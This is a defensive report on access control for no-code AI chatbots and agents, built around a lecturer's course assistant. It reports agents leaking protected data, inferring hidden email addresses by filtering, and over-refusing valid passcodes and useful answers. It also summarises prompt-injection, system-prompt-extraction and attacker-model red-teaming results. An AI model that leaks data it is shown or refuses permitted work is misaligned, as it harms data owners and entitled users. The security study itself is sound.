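The student controls q, but A(u) does not depend on q. If the lecturer replaced the answer key, the student's A(u) would stay the same, and so would the probability of every possible reply. The replies therefore carry no information about the key, however many the student collects. Software controls actions in the same way, by checking the user, the operation and its details, and running the operation only if this user may perform it.

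*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a list of risks kept by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, advises builders not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. If a prompt contains passwords or a list of roles, OWASP considers the leak itself a smaller problem than the application storing the secret where the model could read it and leaving the authorization check to the model. Such checks should be deterministic and auditable, so that the same request always gets the same decision and someone can later find out why.

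One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt mentions a transfer limit of $5,000 a day, which an attacker could learn and then get around. Knowing the limit helps an attacker only if the chatbot enforces it. If the payment system rejects larger transfers, the limit doesn't need to be secret.

### Leaving the secret out, or splitting the chatbot

The simplest control is to delete the answer key from the files and the staff code from the instructions. Teaching assistants then get the key from wherever the staff already keep it. This works on every platform, but the course assistant can no longer help with marking. The University of Iowa (2026) applies the same approach to whole classes of data. Its guidance bars staff from putting student records into custom GPTs, or connecting a GPT to them, without explicit approval, so a lecturer there would also need approval to connect the assistant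 to the marks database.

If the teaching assistants want help with marking, the lecturer can make a student chatbot that contains the problem sets and a staff chatbot that also contains the answer key. OWASP recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, each with only the privileges it needs. Neither chatbot needs a passcode rule, because everyone who can open the staff chatbot is allowed to see the key. This also prevents false refusals caused by a model rejecting a valid passcode. However, the lecturer has to maintain two chatbots and correct any mistake in the problem sets in both.

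The split works only if students cannot open the marking assistant. In a managed workspace, OpenAI lets a builder share a GPT directly with up to 100 recipients, and a group of any size counts as one recipient. The lecturer can share it with a dozen teaching assistants and later remove one without giving the others a new code. Sharing it with the whole workspace would also give access to any students who have accounts there. A public link would be worse, since the University of Iowa warns that the builder then loses control over who uses the GPT.

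A lecturer with a personal account can't share a GPT directly with chosen people, because OpenAI offers direct sharing only in managed workspaces. On a personal account, "invite-only" means that only the owner has access. Even in a workspace, administrators decide who can create GPTs and how widely builders can share them, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. The split between personal accounts and workspaces should remain after the move from GPTs to plugins, since OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* distinguishes skills shared with a particular user from those shared by a whole workspace.

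### A passcode that the platform checks

Some legitimate users, such as an external examiner from another university, have no account in the workspace. For them, a passcode may be the practical choice, as long as the platform checks it. CalStudio, a platform for building AI apps, has a field in each app's settings for an access code, which anyone who opens the app must enter before using it.

This looks much like the lecturer's original rule to a teaching assistant. But the code is in a setting, so the lecturer has no reason to put it in the instructions, and a student cannot get the model to reveal a code it never received.

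People can still pass the shared code on to others. CalStudio lets the builder revoke one person's access, but says the revocation lasts until the builder restores access or the person authenticates again. Someone who remembers the code may therefore get back in, so the lecturer should also change the code when revoking access.

### One-time codes by email

A one-time passcode (OTP) that goes to one person and soon expires is harder to pass around than a shared password. Cheung (2026), in *A Lightweight Email–OTP Access Gate with Multi-Key Rate Limiting*, describes how to control access with such codes on low-code platforms, where builders assemble a workflow from ready-made steps with a little programming. The design is meant for institutions that want to try out a chatbot before they can connect it to their organisation-wide login, and that might otherwise use a shared password or leave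 the chatbot open.

The workflow handles the first messages itself:

1. The visitor types an email address. The workflow checks that it belongs to a permitted domain, such as the university's, and allows three requests per address in ten minutes.
2. The workflow generates a random six-digit code and emails it to that address. It stores only a keyed hash, a value computed from the code and a secret key, so that a leaked database would not reveal the code by itself.
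3. The visitor types the code. The workflow computes the hash again and compares the two values. A code expires after ten minutes, allows five attempts and works once.
4. If the values match, the workflow marks the session as authenticated for eight hours and begins to pass the visitor's messages to the model, up to 60 an hour.

Before step 4, the model receives nothing, so the visitor has no model to persuade. An attacker who doesn't control the mailbox can only guess. If the workflow allows m guesses at a code with N possible values, the chance of success in one window (the life of one code) satisfies

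P ≤ m/N = 5/1,000,000

Over W windows, the chance is at most Wm/N. Suppose an attacker gets five guesses every 15 minutes, which is how long Cheung suggests locking an address after repeated failures. A day has 96 of these windows, so the chance of guessing the code for a particular address within a day is at most 96 × 5/1,000,000, or 0.048%. The attacker's wording cannot raise that chance, because the program only compares two values.

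The bound rises to 14.4% a day if an attacker tries 300 student email addresses, and one success is enough to get in. Cheung therefore treats mass requests across addresses as the main guessing risk. If one internet address requests codes for more than 20 email addresses in ten minutes, the workflow requires extra proof, such as a CAPTCHA, before it sends any more. It doesn't block the internet address outright, because a whole computer lab may share one.

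The calculation covers only guessing, not a student tricking a teaching assistant into reading out a code or someone getting into the assistant's mailbox. It also assumes that the builder has set up every step correctly and that users cannot edit the variable that marks a session as authenticated. Cheung provides a checklist for testing whether the platform protects this variable, and suggests keeping the session's status in an external database if the platform cannot be trusted with it.

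Cheung's paper has not been peer reviewed and reports no trial of the design. It proposes a pilot of four to eight weeks that would record, among other things, how many users complete the login, how long the emails take to arrive and how often the limits block legitimate users. False refusals can occur with this design too, for instance when the emailed code lands in a spam folder.

If students and teaching assistants on the lecturer's course have email addresses at the same domain, a list of permitted domains would let in both groups, so the marking assistant would need a list of individual addresses. The lecturer could not add this workflow to a custom GPT, because OpenAI runs GPTs inside ChatGPT and does not let builders embed them in other websites. The lecturer would have to rebuild the assistant elsewhere.

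A user who passes the gate can try to extract anything the model has. Cheung describes the gate as an outer perimeter, and says that confidentiality often also requires access rules when the system retrieves documents. If the lecturer required the emailed code to use the original course assistant, every student with a university address could still try to extract the answer key.

### Using the person's own account

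Separate chatbots do not work for the marks database because each of the 300 students is allowed to see a different record. The database has to identify the user making each request.

Builders of workspace agents, OpenAI's newer product for organisations, can arrange this without programming if a suitable connection exists. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, they can choose for each connected app between an end-user account, where each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, and an agent-owned account, where everyone shares one connection.

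If the marks system lets each student's account read only that student's record, the end-user option protects the other 299 records whatever the student types, because the marks system will reject the agent's requests for them. The agent-owned option has the same weakness as a connection that uses the lecturer's credentials. For shared connections, OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, with access only to what the agent needs. That reduces what anyone can reach through the agent, but it cannot restrict each student to their own record.

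The same agent can also behave differently depending on where people use it. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent in the messaging service Slack generally relies on a shared connection or one the builder has configured, because Slack cannot pause the run for a user to sign in. A lecturer who tested the agent in ChatGPT and then added it to the course's Slack channel could expose records that were safe in ChatGPT.

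Some other connections routinely use personal accounts. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that even after an administrator adds a custom app to a workspace, each user must link their own account before using it. According to OpenAI, installing a plugin doesn't bypass the permissions of the workspace or the outside service. However, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that restricting an app's direct actions does not necessarily restrict what ChatGPT retrieves from data already synced from that app. Code Interpreter's copies of uploaded files created a similar gap in custom GPTs.

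Builders should also check whose access a platform's "roles" control. Workato's *Agent Studio security*, the documentation of another agent-building platform, describes role-based access for collaborators, which determines who can edit an agent, test it or read its conversation history. These roles don't by themselves determine which records a person chatting with the agent can see. Workato lists verified user access as a separate feature.

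### Checking each action

An agent that uses a person's own account is limited to what that person may do, which can be far more than the task requires. If a lecturer asks an agent to summarise one student's progress, the marks system will also let it read and overwrite everyone else's marks.

The bluntest remedy is to remove operations altogether. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, workspace administrators can manage app actions. If they switch off the action that updates marks, the agent cannot change a mark for anybody, including the course leader, who then has to change marks directly in the database. Uppala's agents likewise could not choose a tool that software had removed from their list.

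Asking the user for approval is a more flexible control. Depending on the GPT and the type of action, ChatGPT may ask the user to approve a request before it sends information or runs the action. This can help an honest user notice that an injection has altered a request. It doesn't stop a student who has talked the assistant into raising their own mark, because that student will approve the request. Someone else has to approve such an action.

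A more precise rule might let only the course leader change a mark, and only to a number between 0 and 100. Software can check all of this given the user's role, the field and the new value. dFlow is a small low-code language for building virtual assistants, meant for people with little experience as well as for developers (Malamas, 2023). More than 200 junior developers took part in its evaluation and gave positive feedback. A later extension adds role-based access control. The builder writes the access rules separately from the dialogue, and software checks the user's authorization while the assistant runs. The feedback suggests that inexperienced people can use the language, but the evaluation came before the extension and didn't test resistance to attack.

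### A test of enforcement at the tool boundary

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured how much a software check adds to written rules. They placed a proxy, a program that relays messages, between an agent and the services it used, so that every request and result had to pass through the proxy.

Applied to the marks database, the proxy would work like this. A student asks for their marks, and the agent requests the whole table. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling and, in this example, which student is signed in, and the agent cannot alter either fact. The proxy then refuses the request, holds it for approval or permits it. Here it permits the request but narrows it to the student's own record. When the result comes back, the proxy removes any other records, then fields the student may not see, such as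 the examiners' private notes, and finally masks sensitive text in what remains. In simplified form, the model receives

x = mask(fields(records(B(ρ))))

where ρ is the narrowed request and B(ρ) is the database's answer.

Two sets of rules govern the proxy. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy can reduce this for a particular agent. In symbols,

allowed(owner and agent) ⊆ allowed(owner)

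Millstone and colleagues prove this under stated conditions, one of which is that all traffic goes through the proxy. The arrangement would suit a university, because the student records office could set the limit and a lecturer could build an agent within it. A careless lecturer could make the agent useless but could not give it access that the office had withheld.

The experiment used invented records in imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two services that organisations use to track tasks and support requests. The researchers gave 71 tasks to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some agents received only a brief description of their role and tools. Others also received six rules about handling data, and a third group had the same rules plus the proxy. The researchers ran each task three times in each condition.

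A failure means that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect. The table gives percentages across the four models. A language model judged whether the agent had done its task. "Safe and useful" means the agent completed permitted work without a recorded failure and without revealing a protected fact in different words.

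| Outcome | No rules | Six rules | Six rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded failure | 63.3 | 57.6 | 0.2 |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Task done | 83.2 | 79.1 | 60.9 |
| Safe and useful | 19.1 | 22.0 | 58.9 |

Most of the failures counted in the 57.6% consisted of protected data reaching the model, rather than being shown to a user. With the six rules, only 3.7% of answers contained an exact protected value. The written rules therefore did much to keep agents from repeating secrets, but little to keep secrets out of their input. A builder who read only the final answers would greatly overestimate the rules' effectiveness. Data in the model's input is still a risk, because a later message might draw it out.

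The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% also gives more weight to scenarios with many tasks. When Millstone and colleagues weighted every scenario equally, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9). The reduction was at least 32 points for each of the four models.

In 20 of the tasks, the agent also faced an attacker, the language model Claude Opus 4.7, which pressed it for up to 15 turns and could change its approach after each reply. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with the six rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the proxy.

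The added security reduced the share of tasks that agents completed from 79.1% to 60.9%. Twelve of the 71 tasks required something that the policy blocked or held for approval, so no agent behind the proxy could complete them. Agents completed 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the proxy allowed the request but altered it or its result, and 90.0% of the five in which it changed nothing. Millstone and colleagues chose tasks in which the policy would usually have to intervene, so the overall drop doesn't predict how often a proxy would obstruct ordinary work, and the five unaffected tasks are too few to estimate it.

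The proxy needed several kinds of control to perform this well. In a separate comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on requests and whole records prevented failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing fields raised this to 69.4%, and masking whole fields and limiting which fields the agent could write raised it to 88.6%. It reached 100% only when the proxy also masked sensitive patterns in free text. On the course, a teaching assistant may be allowed to open a student's record but not to read a medical note in it, so a check that only controls access to the whole record would still expose the note.

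Even the complete proxy left two gaps. In four trials, the final answer contained an exact email address that had never reached the model. The agent had inferred it from a visible name and the domain's usual address format. In another trial, the proxy hid the email field but let the agent filter by it and see the number of matches. By trying different fragments, the agent learned parts of the hidden addresses. A course assistant that hid every mark but reported how many students named Priya Shah had scored below 40 would leak information in the same way. To give the protection described by the first formula, A(u) must therefore exclude both hidden data and anything computed from it.

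The study has other weaknesses. Employees of Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the software, wrote it, and the tests used a simplified prototype with imitation services. A defect in those services affected 116 trials in the main comparison, though excluding those trials changed the estimated reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. The proxy also enforces its owner's policy even when the policy is wrong. If the records office mistakenly allowed students to read the whole marks table, the proxy would always let them.

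### Rules that software cannot easily judge

All these controls depend on facts that a program can look up, such as who is signed in or which field a request would change. The lecturer's rule that the assistant should give hints rather than answers doesn't, because a suggestion to substitute u = x² might be a useful hint for one student and most of the solution for another. A filter could block replies that match the answer key word for word, but it would miss a paraphrase and might block a harmless reply that contained the same number. Withholding the key doesn't help either if the model can solve the problem itself.

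A second model could review each reply before the student sees it. OWASP prefers having an independent system inspect the output, rather than relying on an instruction in the prompt. But a reviewer that is itself a language model also makes mistakes, and the student can influence the text it reads. Millstone and colleagues tested such a reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and recorded failures in 58.6% of trials, compared with none for the proxy. The reviewer saw only what the agent wrote, after data had reached the agent and changes had taken effect. That timing matters less for the hints rule, because the harm is in the reply itself, so a reviewer might be more useful there than the 58.6% suggests. It would still need extra model calls, and in the experiment it sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal.

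Indirect injection can also cause a leak when every access check works correctly. A teaching assistant who uploads an essay containing a hidden instruction is entitled to see the answer key, so the checks allow access to it, and the instruction can still cause the chatbot to leak it.

Software can at least limit the damage. Millstone and colleagues warn about combining private data, untrusted text and a way of sending information out, and recommend removing or controlling one of the three. The marking assistant needs the answer key and the essay to write feedback, but it does not need a way of sending information out. If it has no tool for sending messages, its comments reach the student only after the teaching assistant has had a chance to read them. The lecturer could also divide the answer key by question and have software supply only the part for the essay being marked. A successful injection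 would then expose the answer to only one question, probably one whose deadline had already passed.

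## Why building without code complicates security practice

A lecturer who builds a course assistant in an afternoon will put the answer key behind a real access check only after noticing that it needs one. Organisations that write their own software have a routine for finding such problems. Someone records that the application exists and works out who might attack it. Others review the code, test it, limit what it can reach and log what it does. Outsiders have somewhere to report flaws, and the programmers have a way to fix them. The lecturer would have to do all of this alone, and some of the steps have no obvious equivalent when the program is a paragraph of English.

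### Finding out which chatbots exist

A security team can't check a chatbot it doesn't know about. Conventional software tends to leave traces that help the team list it, such as a purchase order, a server or a code repository. A course assistant that a lecturer builds by filling in a form leaves none of these.

Large companies now have many such chatbots and agents. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) bases the figure in its title on usage records from two of the company's own building tools in November 2025. An agent counted as active if it had handled at least one conversation or automatic run in 28 days, so the figure shows how many companies have such agents, not how much they depend on them. The article also states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work. Its footnote attributes this to a survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals,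 so the 29% may describe those professionals, or their impressions of colleagues, rather than employees in general.

In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security staff, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. In the same survey, 68% said they were highly confident they could see the agents in their organisation. If both questions went to everyone, at least half the respondents (82 + 68 − 100 = 50%) were highly confident and had found an agent they had missed. These answers can be consistent, because a team with a good search tool will find more unknown agents. The survey also covered scripts and automations written by programmers, but 47% named language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins, as a place where unknown agents appear. Token Security, which sells software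 for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

A platform's automatic inventory can partly replace a hand-kept register. According to Microsoft (2026), Copilot Studio administrators can see every agent with its owner and recent use, find orphaned agents, whose owners have left the organisation, and quarantine them. Few organisations seem to have a routine for this last step, as only 21% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

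This kind of inventory covers one platform. If the lecturer built the course assistant on a personal ChatGPT account, the university's list of Copilot Studio agents would not include it. If the assistant were listed, an administrator would see its name and owner but would still have to read its instructions to find the staff code.

### Working out what could go wrong

A threat model sets out who might attack an application, what they could gain and how they might do it. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Opening A Pandora's Box*, made one for custom GPTs shortly before the GPT Store opened. They considered a malicious builder, a malicious user and the two acting together. They then worked through STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat. On a course assistant connected to the marks database, the six might look like this:

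- Spoofing: a student poses as a teaching assistant.
- Tampering: a student raises a mark.
- Repudiation: the student denies it, and the database's records show only the lecturer's account.
- Information disclosure: the answer key or another student's mark gets out.
- Denial of service: one user stops the assistant working for others.
- Elevation of privilege: a student obtains a teaching assistant's rights.

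Tao and colleagues counted 26 possible attacks and confirmed 19 of them at least in part. Their summary lists only 15 kinds, so they apparently counted some kinds once for each type of attacker. Several would be hard for a newcomer to think of. In one, a malicious user alters a program file that a GPT uses to calculate tax, and the next user gets a wrong figure. A lecturer who worried only about students reading the uploaded files would not have considered that students might change them.

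There is little direct evidence about what non-programmers know of such threats. OWASP has a list of ten risks in "citizen development" (software made by people outside the IT department), which grew out of its earlier list for low-code and no-code tools. The first risk on the list is blind trust. OWASP argues that these builders tend to assume that whatever a platform supplies is safe, choose the component that is easiest to reach, and stay with the first template they see. This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but it matters for products such as OpenAI's workspace agents, which offer templates with skills and suggested tools already in place.

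Some builders foresee a threat but misjudge how to prevent it. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes one who told a custom GPT not to reveal its files or instructions and was dismayed that it still did. A single complaint can't show how common this mistake is. The GPTs that Wei and colleagues sampled can't show it either, because many builders who left out defensive wording may have had nothing to hide.

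A platform can give builders a ready-made threat model by warning them about common mistakes. Microsoft lists ten and illustrates them with a hypothetical help desk agent. Someone on the support team connects the agent to a customer database and turns off sign-in, assuming that only colleagues will use it. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent already has more than half of the ten problems. A warning when sign-in is turned off could prompt the builder to reconsider a decision that seemed harmless. But general warnings can't cover facts that only the builder knows, such as which course file is the answer key.

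### Reviewing a rule written in prose

Code review works because a program's text determines what the program does. In the version of the course assistant where software adds the answer key, k, to the model's input only after checking the code, a static analyser (a tool that examines a program without running it) can mark k as sensitive and trace every path by which it could reach the model. If every path goes through the check, k can reach the model only after the check, whatever a student types.

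The lecturer's rule about the staff code enters the same calculation as the key and the student's message. That calculation depends on billions of learned numbers, so there are no program paths to trace. A reviewer can read the rule and agree that it states the right policy, but neither the reviewer nor any existing analyser can work out from it which messages will make the chatbot reveal the key.

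Platforms can, however, analyse the settings around the prompt. Copilot Studio scans an agent during design and again at publication, and warns about missing authentication, overly broad sharing and use of the builder's own credentials. Microsoft also supplies searches for passwords and keys written into an agent's components. Software can check settings because each has a few known values, and it can find many keys because they have a recognisable format. A staff code made of two ordinary words would probably be harder to detect.

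One of Microsoft's ten warnings is about agents with no instructions, because instructions are the main way to keep an agent to its purpose. Software can detect when instructions are missing, but it can't establish that existing instructions work.

Rules written in prose also leave questions open. "Never show the answer key without the staff code" doesn't settle whether the assistant may confirm a student's correct guess, or whether a code typed an hour ago still counts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas, for three tasks and tested models with each requirement stated and left out. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only in some circumstances, the figure was 22.9%.

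An access rule is always conditional, so a builder should be wary of leaving part of one for the model to guess. However, the requirements in the study concerned useful behaviour rather than secrets, so the percentages don't apply directly to access rules. Writing everything down also has a drawback, as Mu and colleagues showed in tests with up to twenty rules. Yang and colleagues likewise found that performance could fall by 19% as they added requirements to the prompt.

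### Testing replies that vary

A program that compares two strings correctly once will do so again with the same strings. A programmer can therefore save a set of tests, run them after every change, and treat any difference in the results as a fault. A language model, however, can respond to the same message with the key one time and a refusal the next. The lecturer can try messages in the preview pane before saving, but a successful test shows only one of the many replies the model could give.

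Statisticians have a simple rule for judging a run of tests without a failure. Suppose that the true failure rate is p and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find how high p could plausibly be, set this chance to 5% and solve:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failure is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time.

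| Tests with no failure | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The assistant could therefore accept the staff code ten times in a row and still refuse a quarter of all correct codes. GPT-4o, which released the protected information for 83.4% of correct passwords in the tests by Sam and colleagues, would accept ten in a row about 16% of the time (0.834¹⁰). To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the lecturer would need 3,000 tests, which would take 50 hours at one a minute in the preview pane.

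The tests also have to resemble what users will send. Typing the same message 300 times gives a bound on the failure rate for that message alone, and the chatbot may respond differently when a teaching assistant puts the code in the middle of a long question. The lecturer could get a fair estimate of false refusals by testing realistic messages collected from the teaching assistants. The rule of three is much less helpful for attacks, because a student can keep trying different messages to find one that works.

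When a test fails, the lecturer rewords the rule. This changes p in f(p ⊕ q), so the earlier successes no longer count towards n. Changing an ordinary program also makes its earlier test results out of date, but the programmer can rerun the saved tests in seconds. The University of Iowa tells staff to test a custom GPT thoroughly before sharing it. Its guidance doesn't say how many tests that requires, and few people would guess that the number is 300.

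### A new model under the same instructions

Even thorough tests cover only the model they were run on, and the platform may replace that model. OpenAI says it kept GPT-4o available in custom GPTs on its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans until April 3, 2026, and then moved those GPTs to the closest equivalent in the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 families. A course assistant that a lecturer tested on GPT-4o in January would have been running on a different model before the end of the spring term, even if the lecturer had changed nothing.

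When OpenAI retires a model, it notifies developers who use its API by email and in its documentation, and recommends a replacement. In one current example, it announced the shutdown of an image model six months ahead. After the shutdown date, the old model stops accepting requests, so an application that nobody has updated breaks and its owner finds out. A custom GPT keeps working, which is more convenient for the students, but nothing prompts the lecturer to check the staff code again.

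*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), a study of the GPT-3.5 period, found that 58.8% of combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy when the model was updated. More than half of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others on the same task, so one builder's good experience with a new model is weak evidence about how another's chatbot will perform. When Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, performance on a requirement fell in 22.9% of cases. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the earlier study counted drops in accuracy on whole tasks, while Yang and colleagues followed individual requirements and treated changes under 1% as stable.

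The details of the second study are mildly reassuring for explicit rules. Updates tended to improve models' performance on stated requirements, while falls of over 20% were nearly twice as common on unstated ones. After one small update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, which the prompts had not asked for. The course assistant might well follow the bare staff code rule more reliably after the move from GPT-4o, but its behavior would be more likely to change where the lecturer had given no instructions, such as on how to treat a nearly correct code.

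Programmers limit the damage by pinning, which means naming an exact model version and staying with it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where possible, along with rerunning a test suite after every update and keeping a few cases that reveal changes in the model's behavior. A custom GPT's settings offer only part of this. Carnegie Mellon University lists model selection among the fields a builder fills in, but the choice lasts only as long as OpenAI keeps the model.

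### Whose permissions the chatbot uses

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Under this principle, the travel chatbot that Tenable prompted to set a price to $0 would not have had permission to edit prices. No-code platforms add a less visible danger, because a chatbot may act with its builder's permissions for everyone who uses it.

When a builder adds a tool that needs a login, they may use their own, which Copilot Studio calls maker-provided credentials. The assistant's access then depends on the builder's. If a lecturer connected an assistant to the marks database this way, then became head of department and gained access to every course, the assistant could gain it too, although nobody had changed its settings.

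Some builders choose maker-provided credentials deliberately. Duffy (2026), writing on Microsoft's support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow through his agent, and considered his own read-only access sufficient for that purpose. The option for maker-provided credentials did what he needed, and a coworker had already found the same solution. He may have been right that the data was suitable for everyone who would use the agent, but the setting doesn't require anyone else, such as the data's owner, to agree.

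According to Microsoft's documentation, tools generally use the user's own credentials by default, and builders who switch a tool to their own credentials get a warning. For certain tools, however, the builder's credentials are the default. A separate administrator setting controls which of the two options builders can choose, and it allows both unless somebody changes it. An organisation that leaves this setting unchanged therefore relies on each builder to heed the warning.

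If an administrator forbids maker-provided credentials in an environment, all its tools, including those in existing agents, immediately switch to the user's credentials. Scheduled agents then fail because they have no user to sign in, so an organisation that needs them can't forbid maker-provided credentials everywhere. For shared applications, OWASP and OpenAI both recommend a service account, and OWASP also recommends monitoring what that account does.

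Borrowed credentials also make logs misleading. In one of OWASP's examples, a user of an application deletes entries from a database, but the database's log attributes every query to the trusted colleague who built the application.

### Logs, repairs and reports

A useful security log records who made a request, what the system decided and why. The staff code rule produces no decision to log. Someone would have to read the transcript and judge whether the assistant released the key properly, and the builder of a custom GPT can't do that.

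Organisations have more options. According to The Decoder, administrators can monitor workspace agents through OpenAI's Compliance API and pause one if something goes wrong. Microsoft says that its security product, Defender, detects all agents made in Copilot Studio and lets security staff search data about them. Monitoring can expose private information, such as an illness that a student mentioned to the course assistant. OWASP therefore warns about excessive logs as well as missing ones.

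A flaw in a no-code chatbot is in some ways easier to repair than one in ordinary software, because the lecturer just edits the sentence and saves it, with no code to rebuild. OpenAI keeps changes in a draft until the builder is ready to release them. Knowing that a repair is needed is harder, because the builder, unlike a Tensor Trust owner, doesn't see the attacks.

The builder also depends on the platform to save a repair. OpenAI's *Custom GPT updates are failing for users* (2026) reported a fault on February 4, 2026, that took about two hours to resolve. A lecturer who discovered a leak during that time might have been unable to correct the instructions. The move to plugins creates a longer-lasting obstacle to repairs, because OpenAI makes the original GPT read-only once the builder has migrated it.

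An honest student who discovers that the assistant gives away the key can email the lecturer, but users of a public chatbot may have nobody to contact. *GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) explained that builders who shared a GPT only by link could remain anonymous to its users, although OpenAI could identify them through their payment details unless they had faked those. Users could report a GPT to OpenAI, but that works better for a malicious GPT, which OpenAI can remove, than for a well-meant but flawed rule that only the builder knows how to correct.

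Ogundoyin and colleagues suggest that users write detailed reviews and that builders check them for signs of flaws. This feedback is better than none, but attackers can also use a public review that describes a leak to find it. Software companies usually ask for such reports in private so that they have time to fix the flaw before it becomes public.

### Early complaints about custom GPTs

Tao and colleagues ended their analysis with a list of recommended changes for OpenAI. Platforms have since dealt with some of these, as the table shows.

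| Complaint in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Users can reach a GPT's uploaded files because its data and theirs share a workspace | Shen and colleagues still downloaded files this way in work published in 2025 |
| Instructions and conversation aren't separated | Training teaches models to rank them, but both still enter one input |
| Users can't decide which actions a GPT may perform for them | Partly met: ChatGPT may ask for approval, and users of workspace agents can set which tools and actions need it |
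| Logging may be weak | Partly met for organisations, whose administrators can monitor agents |
| The platform should scan GPTs for malicious instructions and keep monitoring them | OpenAI has a review process, but Ogundoyin and colleagues were still calling for automated screening in 2025 |

Tao and colleagues had thin evidence for their complaint about logging. They noticed that the temporary workspace had a different identifier in each of a user's conversations, and inferred that investigators might be unable to connect those conversations. But OpenAI could have kept other records that outsiders can't see. The review process is limited. Wei and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that it does not independently verify the privacy and security practices of the outside services that a GPT calls.

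The complaint about instructions and conversation matters most for the staff code. The others concern software around the model, which OpenAI can rewrite.

### What a central platform does better

A no-code builder avoids many mistakes that programmers make. The lecturer has no server to update, no login page to write and no database command to assemble from a student's text. A small web application written with the help of a language model could easily be less secure. OWASP cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode, which gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks and found a known type of vulnerability in 45% of cases.

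A central platform can also correct thousands of chatbots whose builders have never heard of the problem, whereas programmers who fix a flaw in shared code have to wait for every application that copied it to update. Copilot Studio's administrators can change the credentials of every tool in an environment with one setting, and can require a sign-in for all conversations with agents. Microsoft says that if Defender detects signs of an injection, it can also block the agent's action as it happens and alert the security team. Unlike the required sign-in, Defender relies on recognising suspicious behaviour, so it can miss an attack or stop legitimate work.

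These advantages are considerable, and a university would probably be safer with fifty chatbots on a well-run platform than with fifty web applications written by fifty lecturers. They don't extend to the meaning of the instructions, though. A platform can make everyone sign in before opening the course assistant, but it can't detect that one of the many sentences in the assistant's instructions was meant to keep most of those users away from a file.

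Centralisation also means that one bad default affects everybody. In 2021, the security company UpGuard found about 38 million records exposed by applications built with Microsoft's Power Apps. The exposed data included Social Security numbers and vaccination records. According to OWASP, builders had turned on a feature that published a list as a data feed, but the setting that restricted who could read the underlying table was off by default. The software had no bug, and many builders had left that default unchanged.

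Some security failures are outside the builder's control. In 2025, Passion.io, a no-code platform for making apps, left a database with more than 3.6 million records open to the internet without a password or encryption. The database held users' names, email addresses and payment details, along with videos and documents that builders had uploaded. Builders could not have prevented this, because the platform ran the database.

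## Who pays for security and for its failure

Passion.io mistakenly left its database open, which exposed the details of builders who used the platform and of their customers. On no-code platforms, the person who could prevent a failure is often not the person harmed by it. The table shows roughly who would pay for what if the course assistant were one of many such chatbots.

| Cost | Who usually pays | Who else may pay |
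|---|---|---|
| Time to write, test and repair rules | The builder | The employer, if the builder does it in working hours |
| A plan with stronger controls | The employer | The builder, if self-employed |
| Extra tokens for defensive instructions | Whoever pays for usage | The platform, if it charges a flat fee |
| False refusals | The user who is turned away | The employer, whose staff deal with complaints |
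| Abuse of paid usage | Whoever pays for usage | Other users, if a spending limit shuts the chatbot off |
| Losses after a breach | Whoever the leaked material belongs to or describes | The builder, employer or platform, if a law or contract makes them compensate |

Builders can easily overlook false refusals because the refusals mostly affect other people. At GPT-4o's rate, twenty teaching assistants would meet about 33 false refusals in total. If each refusal took up five minutes, the assistants would lose nearly three hours between them, and the lecturer would be unaffected unless the assistants complained.

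Software enforcement can also affect how well a chatbot serves legitimate users. When Uppala removed forbidden tools instead of listing the permitted ones in the instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on legitimate requests rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, but Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The software blocked none of the permitted calls the models attempted, so Qwen's failures came from the model's own output.

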